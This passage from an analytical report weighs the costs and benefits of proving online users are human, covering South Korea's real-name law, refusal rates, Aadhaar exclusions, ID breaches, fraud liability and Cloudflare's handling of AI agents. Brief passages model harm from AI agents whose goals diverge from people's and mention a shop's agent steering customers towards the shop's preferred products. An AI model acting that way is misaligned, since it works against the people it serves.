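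Those numbers can't show that verification made people ruder, because each site decided whether to keep it, and sites with more abuse may have had more reason to do so. Heavy commenters also wrote 48% of the comments on the verifying sites and 21% on the others. But the study gives strong reason not to assume that verified commenters will be polite.

Comments posted through a social media account contained insults less often than other comments (10.7% against 17.0%). Readers could click through to the writer's profile, whereas only the website and the authorities could trace a verified nickname. People who chose to connect their profiles may have been politer to begin with.

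The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law in August 2012. The judges said it discouraged people from voicing dissent for fear of punishment (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*). Cho and Kwon add that the court saw little public benefit in a rule that left out mobile messaging and social networks. The verified sites had also attracted hackers, who presumably wanted the identities. In 2021 the court struck down a similar rule for news sites during elections (ElectionJudgments, 2021, *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*).

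### What the successes share

The two payment rules reduced the frauds they targeted, and both required something the fraudster did not have. A thief with a copied stripe lacked the chip, and a thief with a stolen card number lacked the customer's phone. South Korea's rule required a name, which people who write abuse can provide. To the extent that it worked, it did so by making people afraid of the consequences, so it did not stop those who had nothing to fear or didn't care.

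The payment checks also happen when money moves. With chip and PIN, the customer enters the PIN at the till, and European authentication ties each code to one payment. By contrast, a criminal who passes an identity check at enrolment can collect benefits for months.

How much a stronger check reduces losses depends on how widely it is used. Counterfeit fraud on British cards rose, then fell by 95% as more of the world's terminals began to read chips. Shops and cash machines are part of a few card networks, which could eventually push almost all of them to upgrade. No comparable network controls every website where somebody might post abuse or open a fake account. A human verification rule that covers only the largest websites would therefore start in much the same position as South Korea's law.

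Exemptions matter because they let firms focus time-consuming checks where losses occur. Low-risk payments that skip European authentication have about the same fraud rate as remote card payments in general, so checking every one of them would take up a lot of customers' time and prevent little fraud. Similarly, in the unemployment example, delaying one honest applicant in ten imposes a tenth of the burden of delaying them all.

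Published figures on losses from each kind of fraud made these adjustments possible. Britain could see counterfeit card fraud moving abroad, and European regulators can see criminals turning to tricking customers. American states had only a single, disputed total of fraud losses for the whole pandemic, so they can't tell which of their checks prevented enough fraud to justify the delays.

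## What do wrongful refusals and lost privacy cost?

Honest people usually far outnumber impostors, so even an accurate check can turn away more people than programs. Suppose a service receives 100,000 sign-ups a year, 1% of them from programs. A check that catches 95% of the programs and wrongly refuses 2% of the people would stop 950 programs and 1,980 people. About two in three of the applicants it refuses would be human, even though it classifies 98% of all applicants correctly.

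### How common the impostors are

Let H be the average harm a program does if it gets in, R the cost of refusing one real person, and c the price of one check. The check is worth running if 950H is more than 1,980R + 100,000c, which means H must be more than about 2.1R + 105c. For every program it stops, the service refuses about 2.1 real people and pays for about 105 checks.

If half of the sign-ups come from programs, the same check stops 47,500 programs and wrongly refuses 1,000 people. It then breaks even if each program it stops would have done only about 0.02R + 2.1c worth of harm.

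More generally, let p be the share of sign-ups that come from programs, d the share of programs the check catches and f the share of people it wrongly refuses. For the check to be worthwhile, H must exceed [f(1 − p)R + c]/(dp). The table uses the costs from Ana's payment service, where a check costs £1 and a wrongly refused applicant loses £40, but leaves out the two minutes each applicant spends.

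| Share of sign-ups from programs | Programs stopped | People refused | Harm each program must do to justify the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,998 | £1,894 |
| 1% | 950 | 1,980 | £189 |
| 10% | 9,500 | 1,800 | £18 |
| 50% | 47,500 | 1,000 | £2.95 |

A fake account costs Ana's payment service £500, so the check is worth it if 1% of applicants are fake but not if 0.1% are.

The case for checking gets stronger as AI agents open more accounts. Agents also get past more checks, but that matters less. If the check caught only 20% of programs, the £2.95 in the last row would rise to £14, still far below £189.

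Honest applicants gain nothing from this change. The number of people refused falls from 1,980 to 1,000 only because the example holds total sign-ups at 100,000. In practice, programs will mostly add to the number of applicants rather than replace people. If 99,000 programs join the 99,000 people, the check still refuses 1,980 people.

The check will also turn away some welcome programs. Suppose four in five of the 47,500 are agents like Ana's, running errands for customers, and turning each one away costs £5 in lost business. The check is then justified only if the other 9,500 would each do about £35 of harm, rather than £2.95.

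### Measured refusal rates

Many commercial products refuse far more than 2% of people. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), 3,991 people photographed an identity document and took a selfie on their own phones, once for each of five products. The best product wrongly refused 10.5%, three others refused 14% to 16%, and the worst refused 53.1%. At the best product's rate, the service with 1% fakes would refuse about 10,400 people to stop 950 programs.

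Participants didn't learn whether they had passed, so the study can't show how many would have succeeded on a second attempt. It also leaves out people who gave up partway, who were probably less comfortable with the technology. Fatima and colleagues add that, among the alternatives, visiting an office is less convenient and questions about someone's date of birth are easier for fraudsters to answer.

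Some products do better in a laboratory. The US Department of Homeland Security tested each step separately at a facility in Maryland. Six of the seven document checkers refused too many genuine documents, accepted too many forged ones, or both, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One refused only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. Another refused more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of forgeries.

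Matching a selfie to the photo on a document works much better. The company Paravision reported wrongly refusing under 0.08% of people, although three of the 16 products refused more than half (Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*). Paravision's liveness check, which tests whether the camera is pointing at a live person rather than something like a photograph or mask, refused under 0.5% (Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*). Combining the lowest refusal rate at each step gives about 1.2%, so 2% is achievable, but that combination would also accept about one forged document in seven.

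Some groups face more refusals than others. One of the products that Fatima and colleagues tested refused 15.8% of participants overall, but more than 21% of Black participants and of those with the darkest skin. The most accurate product showed no significant gap. NIST, the US standards agency, explains in *FRTE Demographics* that wrongful refusals depend heavily on the photograph. For example, poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a fixed camera may catch very tall or short people at a bad angle. Services can cheaply fix some of these errors with better instructions and, according to Explore AI Ethics (2019) in its summary of an earlier NIST report, a second attempt.

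### People who can't use the check

In *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) studied how blind and low-vision Americans prove their identity to government services. They analysed 219 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 people. Their tally of interview themes covers only 13 of the interviewees, and all 13 described trouble logging in.

One participant can't get into a Social Security account because the software rejects every photo of an ID card without giving a reason. Another had to leave the login page to fetch a code from her email, and by the time she returned, the page required a new code. "So you just keep going in a loop," she told the researchers. At a Social Security office, the terminal had no braille or raised buttons, so a woman had to bring a friend to read the screen and say her Social Security number aloud.

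That last case shows how a refusal can make security worse, because the woman had to say in public the number that the check was supposed to protect. When a check fails, people who depend on a benefit hand their details to a helper or a stranger, or switch to the post, which a thief can intercept.

The sample is too small to show how often these checks refuse blind people, but it does show that a refusal can cost far more than £40. One Reddit user drove 45 minutes each way to an office 12 times in five months without resolving the problem. That is 18 hours of driving, worth $135 at $7.50 an hour, not counting fuel or delayed payments.

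Some solutions already exist. A participant who struggled with ID.me's face scan could use Apple's Face ID without help, because it guides the user with sound and vibration. Another proved their identity to a company in a video call with a trained employee. If such a call takes ten minutes and staff cost $20 an hour, it costs $3.33. Offering a call to every applicant refused by the service with 1% fakes would cost about $5 for each real person helped, even if all the refused programs asked for one too.

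At the half-automated service, 48,500 applicants fail the check, and only 1,000 of them are people. If all the programs request a call, the cost is about $162 for each real person helped. A rising share of AI agents therefore makes checks easier to justify but raises the cost of correcting their mistakes.

### Pensions and food rations in India

India requires very poor people to pass a biometric check to receive everyday support. Aadhaar, its digital ID, holds fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of 1.4 billion residents, and more than 300 public schemes and benefits require it, according to Pulitzer Center's *No Match* (2026). In the state of Rajasthan, pensioners must use it once a year to prove they are alive. At the department that pays pensions, 76% of fingerprint requests and 69% of face requests succeeded between January and April 2025.

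Those figures count attempts, and one person may try several times. Three attempts at 69% would get 97% of people through if each attempt were independent, but someone whose fingerprints are worn or whose face no longer matches an old photograph is likely to fail again. The Pulitzer Center describes Ghisi Devi, who is about 90, bedridden and hard of hearing. Her fingers are too bent for the scanner, and she has no phone to receive a code. Her face matched only after her grandson carried her into the sunlight.

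Codes sent to phones worked more than 90% of the time, but officials feared that families would use them to keep collecting a dead relative's pension. Each false claim that the check stops saves the state 1,500 rupees a month, and each living pensioner it cuts off loses the same amount. The check must therefore stop more than one false claim for each living pensioner it cuts off, and even that standard understates the harm, because 1,500 rupees matters much more to a poor pensioner than to the state. Rajasthan collects detailed data on failed checks but does not publish it.

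Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, estimate that between 1.5 million and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point when India tightened biometric rules in its largest social protection programme. They also found that corruption fell. Drèze and his co-authors dispute this on Ideas for India, arguing that the experiment, in the state of Jharkhand, produced no evidence that less food went missing after the biometric checks began.

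Officials may not legally deny benefits to eligible people who fail the check, and the government told parliament in March 2026 that alternatives are available (Construction World's *UIDAI Strengthens Aadhaar Authentication And Infrastructure*). But those alternatives can fail too. The Indian news outlet BOOM reports on a mother in Jharkhand who lost her extra food rations ten weeks after giving birth. Her face no longer matched a photograph taken when she was 18, and the one-time code went to her husband's phone in Delhi. Tyagi, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, argues that such exclusion is foreseeable whenever a state makes welfare depend on technology that cannot work perfectly for everyone.

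### What stored documents cost

People who pass a check can also be harmed later if the company keeps their documents. IDScan, a Louisiana company, scans driving licences for entertainment venues, car rental firms and cannabis shops. In September 2026 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a dark-web marketplace was selling access to more than 153 million scans of American and Canadian licences, according to Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*. IDScan confirmed a breach and estimated that hackers had stolen at least 13 to 15 million licences (Whittaker, 2026, in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). A later filing lists 13 million people, according to Gonzales (2026), in *IDScan Breach Filing*. Repeat scans of the same licence may explain part of the gap between the number of scans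 and the number of people.

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, according to The Record. A contractor had been using the photos to review appeals about users' ages. Users who disputed a decision about their age may therefore have lost privacy by submitting ID to support their appeals.

The cost of storing documents depends heavily on how long a company keeps them. If a company has a 2% chance of a breach each year, and a breach costs each person $20 in time and fraud, keeping a scan for five years costs the person it belongs to about $2 on average. That is not far below the $3 that Login.gov charges to verify someone. Deleting the scan after a week cuts the cost to less than a cent. Discord told Fortune (2026) that in a later test of identity checks, it stored users' information for no more than seven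 days.

A breach also weakens other companies' checks, since criminals can use the stolen documents to open accounts elsewhere. People can replace a licence but, as DiResta points out, not their fingerprints.

Documents can also reveal what people do across many sites. If Ana shows her licence to a forum, an online pharmacy and a dating site, each may store the same licence number. Anyone who obtains all three databases can connect her opinions, prescriptions and love life.

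### People who stay away

Some people will avoid a site that asks for proof that they are human, and its operators may never know they have lost them. In a survey by DiResta and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more than 75% of respondents said they would use a credential for financial or medical services, but only about 25% said they would use one for social media.

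Survey answers are a poor guide to what people would do if a site they liked required a credential. But suppose a social network where 1% of sign-ups were fake introduced the requirement, and only a tenth of the reluctant 75% left. For every 100,000 sign-ups, it would lose about 7,400 people to stop 950 programs. If half of its sign-ups came from programs, it would lose 3,750 people to stop 47,500.

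The people who leave are also likely to be those with the most to fear from exposure, such as an employee describing misconduct at work or an activist under an authoritarian government. What they would have written may be far more valuable than the average post, and South Korea's Constitutional Court cited the silencing of dissent as a reason for striking down the real-name law. This loss is harder to estimate than the value of time spent on CAPTCHAs, because nobody can count the comments that people were too afraid to write.

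### What anonymous credentials solve

Personhood credentials would prevent several of these harms because they don't reveal a name. A forum that accepted them would have no licence scans that could leak, and two sites could not match their records of the same user. In *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*, McConvey (2026) concludes that the IDScan breach strengthens the case for such credentials.

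Wrongful refusals would continue if sites shared a single credential, because its issuer would still have to check each person once. Suppose 50 sites each run their own check and wrongly refuse 2% of people at random. The average person would lose access to one site. If all 50 relied on one issuer that wrongly refused 2% of people, only those people would lose access, but to all 50 sites.

Having several issuers helps only if they have different requirements. If three issuers each refused a random 2% of applicants, fewer than one applicant in 100,000 would be refused by all three. But if all three required a photograph of a document, they might all refuse a blind applicant. DiResta therefore argues that no biometric, document or device should be the only way to be recognised, and that people need an easy way to recover a lost credential.

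Credentials would also make unfair bans harder to escape, because the banned person could not come back under a new name.

### The power of issuers

Civil-liberties critics worry most that the use of credentials would spread. After the IDScan breach, Techdirt repeated its long-standing complaint that age verification always turns into identity verification (*Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned*, 2026).

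DiResta, who supports personhood credentials, describes a similar pattern in the history of the Social Security number. The US government created it in 1936 to keep records of Social Security payments, and the card warned against using it for identification. In 1943 President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use the number in new record systems that needed an identifying number. The tax authority adopted it in 1962, and a 1970 law required banks to collect it. Each step was convenient for the organisation that took it, but together the steps turned the number into something close to a national ID.

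Personhood credentials could spread faster because each use takes almost no money or effort. Today, the price and nuisance of an identity check discourage a recipe site from asking for one. If a browser could present a credential in the background, the site would have little reason not to ask. Each site that asked would make life harder for people without a credential, so a wrongful refusal would do more harm even if the issuer's error rate stayed the same.

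The issuer would then have considerable power. A government that could not see where a dissident used her credential could still refuse to give her one. A private issuer might be accountable to its users only through its terms of service. DiResta also warns of a "personhood oligopoly", in which a few large issuers control access to much of economic and civic life. Some issuers may also be unreliable. In leaked audio from 2025, the founder of Humanity Protocol admitted that the company had verified only about one million of the roughly nine million people to whom it had issued IDs.

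Adler and colleagues reply that doing nothing also carries a risk, because if AI-driven deception overwhelms websites, institutions may adopt systems that link people's legal names to everything they do online. An anonymous credential is a clear improvement on such systems, and on uploading a passport to every site, but it is a new barrier on sites that currently ask for nothing.

The overall effect of credentials on privacy therefore depends on which sites adopt them. If ten sites that now demand a licence accept a credential instead, Ana has ten fewer copies of her licence to worry about. If ninety sites that now ask for nothing start requiring a credential, she gains little privacy, and people without one lose access to ninety sites. Adler and colleagues recommend deciding which services should accept a credential in place of an identity document. That would encourage the first outcome,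 but preventing the second would take a rule about when a site may ask for a credential at all. DiResta wants much of the internet to stay open to people who prove nothing about themselves.

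## Who pays, and do markets spend too much or too little?

When a site decides whether to verify that its users are human, some of the costs and benefits fall on people who had no part in the decision. Economists call these effects externalities. A dating app that admits a scammer's fake profile doesn't repay the widower who loses his savings to it, and harm of this kind leads markets to spend too little on verification. Checks also burden users and other sites, which leads markets to spend too much. For example, a recipe site that asks visitors for a credential doesn't compensate people who lack one for the trouble it causes them.

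### Harm that lands elsewhere

A site with an expected loss (vL) of $100,000 a year from fake accounts would spend about $21,600 on verification under Gordon and Loeb's simplest formula, z* = (√(αvL) − 1)/α, with α = 0.0001. Suppose the same fakes cost other people a further $300,000 because fraudsters use them to find victims. The formula should then use the full $400,000 loss, which raises the best total spending to about $53,200.

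When the site spends $21,600, the last dollar reduces its own losses by one dollar and everyone else's by three. Spending another $31,600 would reduce the site's losses by only about $15,800, leaving it about $15,800 worse off, so it has no reason to spend the money. But other people's losses would fall by about $47,400, and society's net gain would be twice what the site gives up.

The gap can be larger for a small site. A forum whose own expected loss is $8,000 spends nothing, because under the formula, spending is worthwhile only when the expected loss exceeds $10,000. If its accounts also help fraudsters do $72,000 of damage elsewhere, the best amount for society is about $18,300.

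Gordon and Loeb later worked with colleagues on a version of their model that includes such losses, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* summarises it. The ceiling is still 37%, but of the firm's own losses and everyone else's combined. In the example above, that raises the maximum spend from $36,800 to about $147,000, so a site that spends half of its own expected loss isn't necessarily overspending.

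Some platforms also gain from fakes, which can add advert views and raise the user count that investors see. If fakes cost a platform $100,000 but bring in $60,000, it loses $40,000 overall and spends only $10,000 on keeping them out. If they bring in $90,000, it spends nothing. Fakes then also harm advertisers, who are paying to reach people.

The trade body for British banks says technology firms profit from scams. Two-thirds of the British scams in which victims are tricked into making a payment begin on technology platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance 'shocked but not surprised' by rise in fraud* (2026). But banks refund many of these victims, so they have a reason to blame someone else, and the share of scams that begin on platforms doesn't measure how much platforms earn from them. A platform full of scammers eventually loses users and advertisers, although perhaps not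 quickly enough to change this year's budget.

Even sites that want better defences may wait for someone else to build them. Suppose a list of phone numbers used by SIM farms costs $100,000 a year to compile and would save each of ten sites $30,000. Together they would gain $200,000 after paying for it, but no site would pay for it alone. A security company can solve much of this problem by compiling the list and charging each site $20,000. But that price would exclude a charity that could afford only $500, even though sending the charity a copy costs almost nothing.

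### Costs that strict sites pass on

The first argument that markets overspend is that services duplicate each other's checks. If five services each check Ana's documents at Login.gov's price of $3, and each check takes ten minutes of her time, worth $1.25, the total is $21.25. One check that all five accepted would cost $4.25. The other four add too little evidence to justify the extra $17.

A site also counts it as a success when an attacker moves to a competitor, even though society gains nothing from that part of the spending. And the site treats its users' unpaid time as free, as Ana's payment service did.

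The formula can include both effects. Let M be the harm the check could prevent, minus any that would move elsewhere, and let k be the full cost to everyone of each dollar the site spends. The best spending is (√(αM/k) − 1)/α. The table starts from the $400,000 of total harm above, and the last column sets k at 2.68, as for Ana's payment service.

| Share of blocked harm that moves elsewhere | Best spending, ignoring users' costs | Best spending, counting users' costs |
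|---|---|---|
| None | $53,200 | $28,600 |
| A quarter | $44,800 | $23,500 |
| Half | $34,700 | $17,300 |
| Three quarters | $21,600 | $9,300 |

The site spends $21,600 in every row because neither users' costs nor harm that moves elsewhere changes its own bill. If users' costs are ignored, it spends too little until three quarters of the harm moves elsewhere. If they are counted, it spends too much once a third of the harm moves. Evidence on how much harm moves is poor, even for chip and PIN.

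Markets can spend too much on verification at some sites and too little at others. A shop selling concert tickets mostly protects its own stock, and the bots it blocks will try another shop, so it probably checks too much. Bots that open accounts with a social network, email provider or phone company do most of their damage elsewhere, so these companies probably check too little, unless their checks are very tiresome for honest users.

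### A model in which everyone checks too little

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that, in a market left to itself, firms that deploy AI agents will check the agents' work too little before relying on it. They expect the cost of getting work done by agents to fall much faster than the cost of checking it, because checking depends on scarce human time and experience.

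In the model, harm is (1 − τ)(1 − s)L, where L is the amount of work that agents do, s is the share of it that people can afford to verify, and τ measures how closely the agents' goals match what people want. With 1,000 units of work, 60% of it verified and τ at 0.9, the harm is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 40 units.

Many identical firms each choose an amount of checking, v. Each extra bit of checking costs a firm more than the last. Checking by any firm raises s for all of them, because it produces tools, precedents and knowledge about failures that others can use. Each firm bears only a fraction, ϑ, of the harm to society. It therefore checks until:

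κ′(v) = ϑ(1 − τ)L × ∂s/∂V

The left side is the cost of a little more checking. The right side is the harm that this extra checking prevents, multiplied by ϑ, the share of the harm that the firm bears. V is all firms' checking combined. A planner who cared about everyone would set ϑ at 1. When ϑ is less than 1, firms check less than the planner would, and as ϑ approaches zero they stop checking.

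The model implies that firms spend too little on checking, but not by how much. Suppose each firm bears a quarter of the harm, as in the $400,000 example. If the cost of checking is proportional to the square of v, and each unit of checking raises s by the same amount, firms do a quarter of the checking that the planner would choose and spend a sixteenth as much on it. With Gordon and Loeb's formula, they spend about 41% of the best amount. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate ϑ from data, and they leave the full formal treatment for a later version of the paper.

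The model assumes infinitely many small firms, so no single firm could noticeably change the total amount of checking. Under this assumption, firms that cared only about their share of the common harm would do no checking. The equation makes sense only if ϑ stands for something more direct, such as a firm's liability for its own agents' mistakes.

Their second version uses liability in this way. A firm spends more on checking when it must pay more for unverified failures or runs more agents, and less when its agents are better aligned. This fits human verification fairly well, because a platform's incentive to keep out fakes should also depend on how much they cost it.

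The main result fits less well, because in the model a firm's checking can only help other firms. A site that shares its list of fake accounts does help its neighbours, but one that only makes itself harder to attack may send its attackers to them. The model also leaves out people who lose time to a check or are wrongly rejected by it. With those effects included, firms could check too much. Catalini and colleagues explain well why firms underinvest in shared knowledge about fakes, but they do not provide evidence that the average website should ask its visitors for more proof.

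### Who pays for an agent's mistakes?

Cloudflare made a more specific complaint in November 2026, in *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*. It lists 14 problems that agents create and concludes that websites bear the cost of nearly all of them, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). The examples include disputed purchases, abused passwords, and articles that agents read without anyone seeing the adverts.

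Cloudflare's argument concerns agents that run on a company's servers, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. Websites can see the agent but not the customer using it. Sites used to be able to block intermediaries such as VPNs and ask visitors to switch them off, but Cloudflare argues that this stops working once most traffic comes from agents. It wants users and sites to owe each other the same duties whether or not the user goes through an agent.

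Suppose 1,000 people use the same agent to shop at a site, each worth $5 in profit, and one of them does $2,000 of damage with stolen cards. Blocking the agent would cost the site $4,995 in profit from the honest customers, so it accepts the $2,000 loss. The company running the agent knows which customer is responsible and could ban that person for almost nothing, but it has little reason to if the site bears the loss. Cloudflare now lets sites act on a "Hashed User ID", a scrambled code for one account behind a shared agent, so the site can block the thief and keep the other 999 customers.

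This is a good reason to put part of the cost on agents' operators, who can prevent the harm most cheaply, but it doesn't show that the costs are large. Rijo notes that the post gives no figure for current agent traffic, and a list of 14 problems doesn't show how much money each one involves. Agents also bring sites customers.

Cloudflare profits if websites find the argument convincing. *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), a post from September, advertises tools for seeing automated visitors, deciding which to admit and charging them. The November post describes three controls that customers could use the same week.

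### Making firms refund the victims

Britain has tried the most direct remedy, making firms pay. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most customers whom criminals trick into sending money within the UK. The refund is at most £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms each pay half. Firms can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who were careless.

The receiving firm's half matters most for human verification. The criminal needs an account to collect the money, often in the name of a "mule" who moves it on. Before the rule, a bank that opened such an account usually lost nothing when someone used it for fraud, but now it has to cover part of the loss.

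*Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (Frontier Economics, 2026), a review commissioned by the regulator, found that the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, handling claims and compliance, so the net gain was £17 million to £29 million. That figure excludes refunds because they move a loss from one party to another.

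The rule covered every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no control group. Its best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that losses fell most at the firms with the highest fraud rates beforehand, which had the most to gain from improving. But firms had other reasons to improve, and the gain disappears if the rule caused less than about 60% to 77% of the fall, or if more than about 23% to 40% of the prevented fraud moved somewhere the rule doesn't cover, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Frontier Economics thinks some fraud may have moved, but still calls its estimate conservative because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

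Later figures are less encouraging. Losses to scams of this kind rose 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026, according to UK Finance data reported in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). That total includes scams the rule doesn't cover, and UK Finance counts each case when a firm closes it, sometimes long after the victim paid. The delay could explain part of the increase, but this explanation is weaker for cases closed 15 months or more after the rule began.

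The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence that refunds have made customers reckless or driven firms out of the market, as some critics feared, even though firms now refund 97% of the claims that the rule covers. The finding about customers is only mildly reassuring, because just 24% of consumers in a survey knew about the rule, and the rest could not have become careless because of it.

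Platforms where the scams begin pay nothing under the rule. The regulator wants technology and telecoms firms to do much more, and plans to publish data on which platforms fraudsters use. Charging platforms a share of the refunds would give them the same incentive to prevent scams that receiving banks now have, but someone would have to prove where each scam began. That is possible when a scam starts with a marketplace advert, but difficult when the victim met the scammer on one app, moved to another and paid three months later.

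Liability also works badly when the harm is spread thinly across many people or nobody can value it. If 52 fake answers distort an opinion poll, no victim can document a financial loss.

### Fees and taxes

With a fee, the visitor pays instead of the site. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) describes a scheme in which AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles the bills and payments. According to Manic's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (2026), in August the company also announced wallets that let agents pay for access, with proof of identity optional.

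If a publisher loses one cent of advertising when an agent reads a page, a one-cent fee covers the loss, and the publisher doesn't need to know whether the reader was human. Such fees could replace much of the human verification on sites that worry mainly about server costs and lost advertising. They would not prevent deception, because a scammer on a dating app would willingly pay a cent per message.

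A government could instead tax platforms for the fakes they admit. Suppose the site in the first example would admit 10,000 fakes without a check, so each does $30 of harm to other people. A tax of $30 per fake would make the site face the full $400,000. It would spend $53,200 on checks and still owe about $47,400 in tax on the roughly 1,580 fakes that got through. Auditors would have to find the fakes, perhaps by sampling accounts. If they found only half, the tax would have to be $60 for each fake found.

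The tax should also be lower than $30 if the site can make its users do the work of verification without pay. Counting users' costs, the best level of spending in the example is $28,600, and a tax of about $4.90 per fake is enough to produce it. A $30 tax would make the site's checks far too strict. Refunds and fines for admitting fakes can have the same effect, because they give firms a strong reason to refuse doubtful customers. A regulator could correct this by also charging firms for wrongful refusals. According to Frontier Economics, Britain's refund rule seems to have made some payments more awkward, but there is little evidence so far of serious wider harm.

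### Public provision and shared standards

Some parts of human verification are well suited to public funding. Catalini and colleagues argue that governments should pay for tests, audit formats and records of rare failures, because companies that collect this information tend to keep it to themselves, and others then repeat their mistakes. The list of SIM farm numbers is a simple example. If it were free and public, the charity that couldn't pay could use it too.

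The same reasoning applies to credentials. A state that already keeps identity records can issue them cheaply, and charging for each use discourages sites from adopting them in place of a more intrusive check. Login.gov's minimum monthly charge discourages small agencies in this way. Catalini and colleagues also want governments to provide stronger identity systems, but they warn that a central database is a single point of failure that capable AI agents could attack. They think a decentralised cryptographic system may be more resilient.

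Shared standards cost much less than public provision. Without a shared standard, 20 companies that run agents and 10,000 shops might need up to 200,000 separate arrangements to recognise each other. With one, each company and shop adopts the standard once, for a total of 10,020 adoptions. In Web Bot Auth, an early example, an agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests so that a site can check who runs the agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both use it (Lohe and Allen, *Securing agentic commerce*).

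This kind of standard doesn't make anyone liable for what a signed agent does. The signature also doesn't prove that a customer approved a purchase, which the card schemes have to establish separately. Cloudflare says a new coalition will take proposals on that problem to standards bodies, but Rijo points out that it hasn't named the members.

### One credential and the power of its operator

Ana and the five services would save $17 by sharing one check. If each of America's roughly 265 million adults went through five such checks in five years, sharing would save about $900 million a year. With only two checks each, it would save about $225 million a year.

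A single operator could keep much of that saving. Each service would pay up to $3 to avoid running its own check, so the operator could collect nearly $15 for one check that cost it $3. The services would then save almost nothing, though people would still save 40 minutes each.

The operator could also decide who gets in. Cloudflare doesn't issue personhood credentials, but its treatment of agents gives some idea of that power. In September 2026 it began blocking AI agents by default on pages with adverts, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* (2026). Site owners can choose other settings, but many people never change a default. Ingram, in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, calls the company "a giant middleman".

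Cloudflare's use of Web Bot Auth also shows why an open standard isn't enough to prevent gatekeeping. Anyone can sign requests, but Cloudflare classifies an agent as a "signed agent" only if it follows the company's own policy, as *The age of agents* explains. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* praises the signatures and criticises the list. Developers have to apply, meet the policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes inactive agents. These rules are reasonable for a company protecting its customers, but they are harder on new developers, whose agents have little traffic because sites don't yet recognise them.

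With a credential for people, a refusal by the operator would do more harm, since the person refused may have nowhere else to go. Having several issuers would reduce the operator's power, and the saving is large enough to pay for them. Suppose each issuer costs $50 million a year to run, apart from the checks themselves. Four issuers instead of one would add $150 million, which is less than the saving even if each adult goes through only two checks. Competition would also keep the price close to $3.

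It would work only if sites accepted all four issuers. Once the two largest covered 95% of a site's customers, the site would have little to gain from accepting the others, and people who depended on those would lose access. A law requiring large sites to accept every approved issuer would fix that, but it would also force sites to trust the least careful issuer until the regulator withdrew its approval.

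## When is it cheaper to check something else?

A concert venue that sells tickets only to humans blocks a program that books a seat for a fan, but allows a tout to buy twenty seats by hand. Even a perfect check would make both mistakes, because the venue cares about who ends up with the seats, and the check doesn't measure that. Similarly, many services want to prevent theft, overloaded servers or duplicate claims, and they can often address those problems directly for less money than verifying that users are human.

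### Customers who arrive as programs

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", and one of its examples is an AI assistant that books concert tickets. A single visit can also include both a person and a program. Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes shoppers who browse a store themselves and then have an assistant check out. That store can't learn who pays from a puzzle on the home page, and a puzzle at the checkout may lose a customer who has already chosen.

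*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) explains why people will want such agents. People use an agent because it chooses better than they would, or slightly worse for much less effort. Say Ana would need two hours to find the best fridge, and her time is worth £15 an hour. An agent charges £1 and picks a fridge worth £10 less to her than the best one. It saves her £30 of time, so she is still £19 better off. A shop that blocks the agent either costs her that £19 or loses the sale to a shop that admits it.

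Shahidi and colleagues also warn that agents can clog a market even when each person has a good reason to use one. Many employers now receive several times as many job applications as they used to, which makes it harder to pick the right person. But employers have no reason to object to a program that sends one good application, so limiting applications would address the problem better than banning programs.

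Some sites have less respectable reasons to ban AI agents. Shahidi and colleagues note that a shop's own agent can steer customers towards products the shop prefers, and a humans-only rule would protect that agent from competition with customers' own agents.

Most of the fraud losses reported to the FBI in 2025 came from deceived or threatened people who sent the money themselves. In *‘Prove you're human’ is the wrong security question in agentic commerce* (Davison, 2026), Judy Winn, head of security at the payment company Peach Payments, therefore suggests that sites instead ask visitors to "Prove you're an authorised agent acting within scope."

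### When only a count of people will do

This argument fails for services that must give each person only one of something, such as a vote, a place in a survey or a relief payment, because one person may hold several accounts and use them all without misbehaving in any other way.

Charging doesn't solve this problem. If each vote cost £1, the richest campaign could buy the most votes, and honest voters would have to pay too. Limits on each account don't solve it either, because someone with ten accounts gets ten allowances. Requiring a log-in has the same weakness, as Shahidi and colleagues point out, since a banned user can open another account.

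Cheap concert tickets fall into this group only because the seller chooses to keep them cheap. Suppose a band sells 10,000 tickets at £50 that fans would buy for £150. Touts could make £100 on each ticket, or £1 million in total. The band could end touting without checking anyone by charging £150, but it wants poorer fans to come, so it needs to limit tickets per person. At £3 per buyer, a proof of personhood would cost £30,000, or 3% of what the touts could make.

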